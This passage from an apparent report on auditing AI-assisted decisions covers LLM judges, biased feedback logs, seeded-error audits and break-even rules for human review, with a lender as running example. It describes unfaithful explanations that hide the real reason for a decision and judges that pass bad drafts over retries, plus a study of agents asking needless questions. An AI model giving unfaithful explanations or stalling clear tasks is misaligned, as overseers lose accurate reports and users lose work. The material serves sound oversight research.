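Over 75% of the explanations eventually passed. More retries would have helped a little, but they couldn't make up for a model that wrote poor explanations. One of the four models tested stayed below 50% even after 12 retries.

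Human feedback changes the instructions for the judge that accepts or rejects each explanation. Trained raters labelled about 900 examples and wrote down why each bad one failed. Software then compared the judge's verdicts with theirs and rewrote the instructions where they differed. It also looked for cases where the judge and the raters had rejected the same explanation for different reasons. The writer uses the judge's reason as its instruction for the next draft, so a wrong reason would lead to the wrong revision even if the rejection was correct. Including these cases made the judge better at rejecting bad explanations on two of the three criteria. On the third, it was already close to its limit.

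At least three people also rate each of about 300 new explanations a week. The judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. It stayed within that limit throughout the five-week trial, so the automatic retuning has not been tested in live use. The human reviewers found problems that the scores did not reflect, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians who share a category but come from very different cultural settings. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writers change the guidelines, and the new rule applies to every later explanation.

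The judge is given the explanation and the catalogue data for the titles it mentions. It can check that the film is a holiday romance and that the comparison makes sense, but not that the recommendation system chose the film for that reason. The system writes explanations for each title, not for each member, and another model later picks the one that suits the member best, so an explanation that matches the actual reason for a recommendation does so partly by luck. The human raters can't check the actual reason either, so their agreement with the judge is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

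Retries also give the judge more chances to pass a bad explanation. If every draft is bad and the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, independently each time, the chance that it passes one within four attempts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Raters who sample the explanations that passed after revision, as Netflix's do, may notice these mistakes.

The arrangement seems reasonable for film recommendations. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles than those who saw none, and a misleading explanation wastes an evening at worst. A lender using the same arrangement would have to send the case to an officer after three failures instead of dropping the explanation, because it owes declined applicants the actual reason. Its judge would need the results of tests on the model, such as the applicant's score with a different postcode, as well as the explanation's text.

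### Using interventions to find the fault

Developers can also use corrections to find the source of a model's errors. Liu and colleagues trace a bad response back to the human preferences that probably led to it, reduce their influence on the reward model, and retrain the language model. If a lender's model kept writing "short employment history", this method might identify the old ratings that had rewarded the phrase.

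In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) use interventions to locate the computation behind a mistake. They studied small AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, when told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, the agent asks which draft, even though there is only one. A rule-based overseer marked each needless question, and people who judged the same cases without seeing its verdicts largely agreed with it. The researchers compared the model's internal activity just before it asked a question with its activity just before it acted, and found a direction that separated the two.

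Strongly shifting the activity along that direction turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions in five families of models. A milder shift worked in only 12–20% of cases in four of those families, though shifts of the same strength in random directions had no effect. In those four families, the models' internal activity represented the request as clear, but they still asked a question. Training them to recognise clear requests would therefore have targeted something they could already do.

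The researchers compared ways of applying the correction on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B model. When software shifted the model's activity at the right moment, total failures over three runs of 200 tasks fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. With a written instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, the overseer had to step in more often. Fine-tuning on the corrections made this model stop asking some questions it should have asked, although it worked well in nine of ten runs on the other model families. Fine-tuning only the layers the researchers had identified worked on Qwen but failed on three other families. Neither of their two rules for predicting which method would work proved reliable.

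The fault in this study was an unnecessary question rather than a wrong explanation, and the overseer always knew the correct action. An officer's "right answer, wrong reason" mark is a much less reliable label than the overseer's, so the lender should examine the model's internals only for the cases where changing the postcode changed the decision.

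## Checking the review in operation: biased feedback and seeded errors

Developers who use operators' feedback to correct a model work from a log of which explanations the operators accepted and which they flagged. The log reflects what operators noticed and the mistakes they made, so it does not reliably show which explanations were right.

### What a feedback log contains

Suppose a lender's officers review 10,000 explanations, of which 5% are wrong. They flag 20% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones.

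| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Right explanations | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| All explanations | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 290 flags are correct. The officers wrongly flag just one accurate explanation in 50, but accurate explanations are 19 times as common as inaccurate ones, so this produces 190 false flags. The officers also approve 400 inaccurate explanations.

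If developers retrain on this log and treat every unflagged explanation as a good example, four out of five wrong explanations will be labeled "good". Even a model that could separate right from wrong perfectly would learn that a wrong explanation has only a 20% chance of being flagged. If it then output the more likely label, it would label every explanation "good". Developers could still use the log to decide which explanations to check more closely, because wrong explanations are ten times as likely as correct ones to be flagged.

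Officers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose the 500 wrong explanations consist of 200 with false content, 100 with wrong reasons and 200 that are unfaithful. If officers flag 40% of the first group, 20% of the second and none of the third, they again make 100 correct flags. Retraining would discourage false content and, to a lesser extent, wrong reasons, but it would treat all 200 unfaithful explanations as good examples. The model could then write more of them, much as it does when ratings reward convincing explanations.

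*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a related problem, in which each round of training data mixes examples labelled by people with examples labelled by the previous model. Retraining on the growing dataset made classifiers more accurate but also more biased. An explanation that an officer approves without checking is much like a model-labelled example, because nobody independently judged it to be right.

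A lender that knew how often its officers flag wrong and right explanations could recover the true error rate. If *f* is the share of all explanations flagged, *c* the share of wrong ones flagged, *w* the share of right ones flagged and *e* the error rate, then *f* = *ce* + *w*(1 − *e*), so

*e* = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 5%

The result is very sensitive to *w*. If the lender assumed its officers wrongly flagged 2.5% of correct explanations, the same log would imply an error rate of 2.3%. The lender can't get *c* or *w* from the log, so it has to measure them separately.

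### Labels that follow the model

An approval is weaker evidence when the officer saw the model's output first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions change people's labels. They hired 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations with themes from a list. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccines, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

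Working alone, people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. In one of these groups, the number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

The researchers then graded GPT-4's answers against each set of labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of right labels it finds. The same answers scored 0.47 against the labels people made alone and 0.79 against the labels people made with GPT-4's suggestions.

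Researchers usually take agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but that check would not have revealed the problem here. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators accepted was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

The themes were open to interpretation, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been good ones that people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what text reveals about its speaker, annotators missed, for example, that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, but the model identified it. Annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement, so the study could compare the two. A large gap between blind and assisted labels is a sign that suggestions are influencing officers, but someone still has to work out which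 labels are better.

The first answer still needs to be hidden when the second reviewer is an AI. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed language models an earlier verdict on the text they were judging. On human-labelled company data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Telling the models to disregard the earlier label did not reduce the total effect, although it improved accuracy somewhat on the company data.

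### Outcomes the lender never sees

Because a lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, a catch rate based on repayment records covers only wrong approvals.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives an idea of what is missing. It uses 59,593 applications to Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. Kreditech accepted 39,579 applicants, rejected 18,047, and gave loans to another 1,967 without scoring them. The unscored group defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted applicants.

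If the unscored group was typical of everyone who applied, the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones, so the scoring was useful. But if 10% of accepted borrowers defaulted, about 32% of the applicants Kreditech rejected would have defaulted, and roughly two-thirds would have repaid. Lending to all the rejected applicants might still have lost money. An officer could not tell from the records which declines were mistakes.

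Lenders often try to fill this gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested this on data from a randomised trial and found that it improved scoring models only modestly. Adjusting the model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more promising. Using the adjusted evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

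A lender can get the most direct evidence by approving a small random group of applicants regardless of what the model recommends. This costs the lender money and may harm borrowers who can't repay, so it makes sense to keep these loans small.

### Errors too rare to hold attention

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and professional airport screeners.

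*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output, because people tend to overlook the errors that remain. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. A lender may therefore have to spend more on review as its model improves. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank executives have started to worry about bored staff missing mistakes by models that are usually right.

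Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One common explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them where they haven't looked. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

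The effect may be smaller in lending, because an officer reads a paragraph about one applicant instead of scanning a crowded image for a gun. It is also hard to see in the log, because a drop in flags could mean either that the model has improved or that officers are missing more errors. Shorter review times would be a reason to suspect missed errors, but to be sure, the lender has to test whether officers catch errors it already knows about.

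### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

Nineteen experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the 795 procedures they performed without AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so seasonal variation, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

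A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after statistical adjustment.

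Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, so any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial does not rule out a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

Like the Polish doctors, loan officers use an automated system every day. If they regularly decide some applications without it, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, the lender can compare the results with their scores from before the system was introduced. Without those earlier scores, the lender would find it hard to tell how much skill the officers had lost.

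### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the same problem with rare targets, and many deal with it by planting known ones. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again with the projection removed.

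Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). American airports have a similar rule with monthly monitoring, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO (2016). The GAO recommended that airports submit complete results and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) analyse them nationally, and the TSA agreed.

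Public evidence that TIP makes screeners better is fairly limited, partly because American performance data are secret. Becker and colleagues mention earlier research in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said TIP made the job more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have differed in other ways.

Laboratory evidence is stronger. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary displays, the students' hit rate on the ordinary ones rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the gain was in detecting the letter the researchers planted more often.

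In another experiment, some students saw planted targets of only one letter. They found that letter more often but did not get better at finding the other. A lender that plants only false employment dates might therefore not improve its officers' ability to spot bad reasons.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among breast scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation that can afford a second reviewer may therefore do just as well without seeded errors.

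TIP is more clearly useful for measurement. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better on the covert tests. But on average, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. A lender should likewise expect its officers to do somewhat worse on real errors than on planted ones.

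Some projections are too easy because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for sampling, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for those flaws instead of weapons.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no projection is present. Similarly, an officer who flags a real error and sees "not a test" could assume that nothing is wrong.

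### An audit for the lender

A lender could adapt the airports' method in four steps:

1. A second officer decides a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendation, the explanation or the first officer's decision. The second officer then reads the explanation, still without knowing whether the first one flagged it, and a tester changes the inputs to check whether it matches the model.
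2. The auditor plants errors of all three kinds among the cases that officers review as usual.
3. The auditor calculates the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate separately, once for recommendations and once for explanations.
4. The auditor repeats the planted test after every model update.

The random sample matters most for cases that nobody would otherwise review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When reviewers saw only cases that an AI had flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. When they also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way, 25 to 27 did. The AI had no means of detecting some kinds of error, even when it found all the others.

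*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes limiting the share of errors that escape audit. Its formula assumes that an audit always finds the error, but human reviewers miss some. If the audited cases contain 60% of a lender's errors and officers catch 40% of the errors in those cases, they catch only 24% of the total.

Each kind of error needs its own method of planting:

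| Kind of error | How to plant it | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Change "nine years" to "nine months" in the explanation and leave the employer's letter alone. | The officer compares the two and marks a false statement. |
| Wrong reason | Use a case where tests show that the model relied on the postcode, and the explanation names it. | The officer objects to the postcode as a reason. |
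| Unfaithful explanation | Use a case where the postcode decided the outcome, and substitute a true statement about employment. | Someone asks for a test of the model, and it reveals the postcode. |

The lender shouldn't expect officers to catch the unfaithful explanations by reading them. These cases test whether the whole process, including the people who test the model, would find the problem.

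Planted errors must never reach an applicant, so the auditor should use closed cases or hold the decision until the officer has seen the correct version. The errors must also stay out of the training data. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss.

Real past mistakes are the best models for planted errors, because an auditor who invents errors can easily produce a mix that doesn't resemble the lender's actual ones. Litvak says it is unknown how closely the 100 errors he planted in psychology papers match the errors that real papers contain. Planted errors also need to be replaced regularly. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose to about 90% over four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images,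 although the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year.

An update is a good reason to repeat the test because the new model may make mistakes that officers haven't learned to expect. When the AI got worse in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, most of the doctors didn't mention it even when asked directly.

### How many cases an auditor needs

A random sample can show whether the system makes errors at all. If a share *p* of cases is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs:

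| Error rate | Random cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The auditor must also recognise the error. At a 2% error rate, someone who recognises only 80% of errors would need to check 186 cases to have the same chance of finding one as a flawless auditor checking 149. If the flawless auditor finds nothing wrong in 149 cases, the error rate is probably below 2%, but it could easily be 1%.

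Those 149 cases would contain about three errors on average, far too few to estimate a catch rate. Planting 100 errors takes much less work than collecting 100 natural ones, which would require the auditor to check about 5,000 cases.

If officers catch 37 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 47% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions). If they catch 148 of 400, the range narrows to 32–42%, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many planted errors.

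Splitting 100 planted errors among the three kinds leaves too few of each to measure how often officers catch them. If officers catch 12 of 33 false statements, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 53%. The lender would do better to plant 100 errors of each kind, spread across all its officers. Even then, a fall from 37 catches out of 100 to 27 after a model update could be due to chance.

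Comparing individual officers requires more planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. This means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. When the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If 2.9% of applications contained planted errors, the rate at that airport, an officer who reviews 40 applications a day would take about 86 working days to see 100 of them.

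Planting errors may also improve the catch rate it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit in their experiments to people coming to expect more targets. If the lender stops planting errors once the catch rate is good, that rate may no longer apply.

### The break-even rule

Once the lender knows both rates, it can work out whether its officers make the recommendations more accurate or less. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful-override rate. Officers see errors in a share 1 − *A* of cases and catch *c* of them. If they put each caught error right, accuracy rises by *c*(1 − *A*). They also see correct recommendations in a share *A* of cases and spoil *w* of them, which lowers accuracy by *wA*. The final accuracy is

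*A* + *c*(1 − *A*) − *wA*

so review helps when

*c*(1 − *A*) > *wA*

Suppose the AI is right in 98% of 10,000 cases and officers wrongly override 1% of its correct recommendations. They introduce 98 errors into the 9,800 correct cases, so they must fix more than 98 of the AI's 200 errors to reduce the total number of errors. This requires a catch rate above 49%, which is higher than the rate in several of the experiments on real operators.

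| AI accuracy | Catch rate needed with 1% wrongful overrides |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 9% |
| 95% | more than 19% |
| 98% | more than 49% |
| 99% | more than 99% |

Above about 99%, even perfect detection can't make up for a 1% rate of wrongful overrides.

The rule applies to explanations as well. In the log example, 95% of the explanations were right to begin with, and the officers flagged 20% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. If developers replaced every flagged explanation, fixing the wrong ones and spoiling the right ones, they would spoil 190 for every 100 they fixed. The officers would have to flag more than 38% of the wrong explanations for the replacements to fix more than they spoiled.

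Small errors in measuring *w* greatly change the catch rate needed. If an auditor finds 10 wrongful overrides among 1,000 correct recommendations, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. At 98% accuracy, the catch rate needed could be from 27% to 90%. A lender with an accurate model should therefore put at least as much effort into counting wrongful overrides as into planting errors.

The rule also assumes that officers repair every error they catch and that all mistakes are equally serious. If they repair only 80% of the errors they catch, the required catch rate at 98% accuracy rises from 49% to about 61%. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, a catch rate of about 10% is enough.

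Checking also takes officers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which looking up one line of a draft takes 3 minutes and a missed error uses up 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 27 in 600 drafts, or 4.5%, contain an error. At a 2% error rate, the full check would take 27 minutes per draft and save an average of 12.

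A shorter check can still be worthwhile. In a test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, one lookup caught 32% of planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. At a 2% error rate, the single lookup would take 3 minutes and save nearly 4. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and no human reviewers, so a lender would need to time its own officers before cutting their checks to one lookup.
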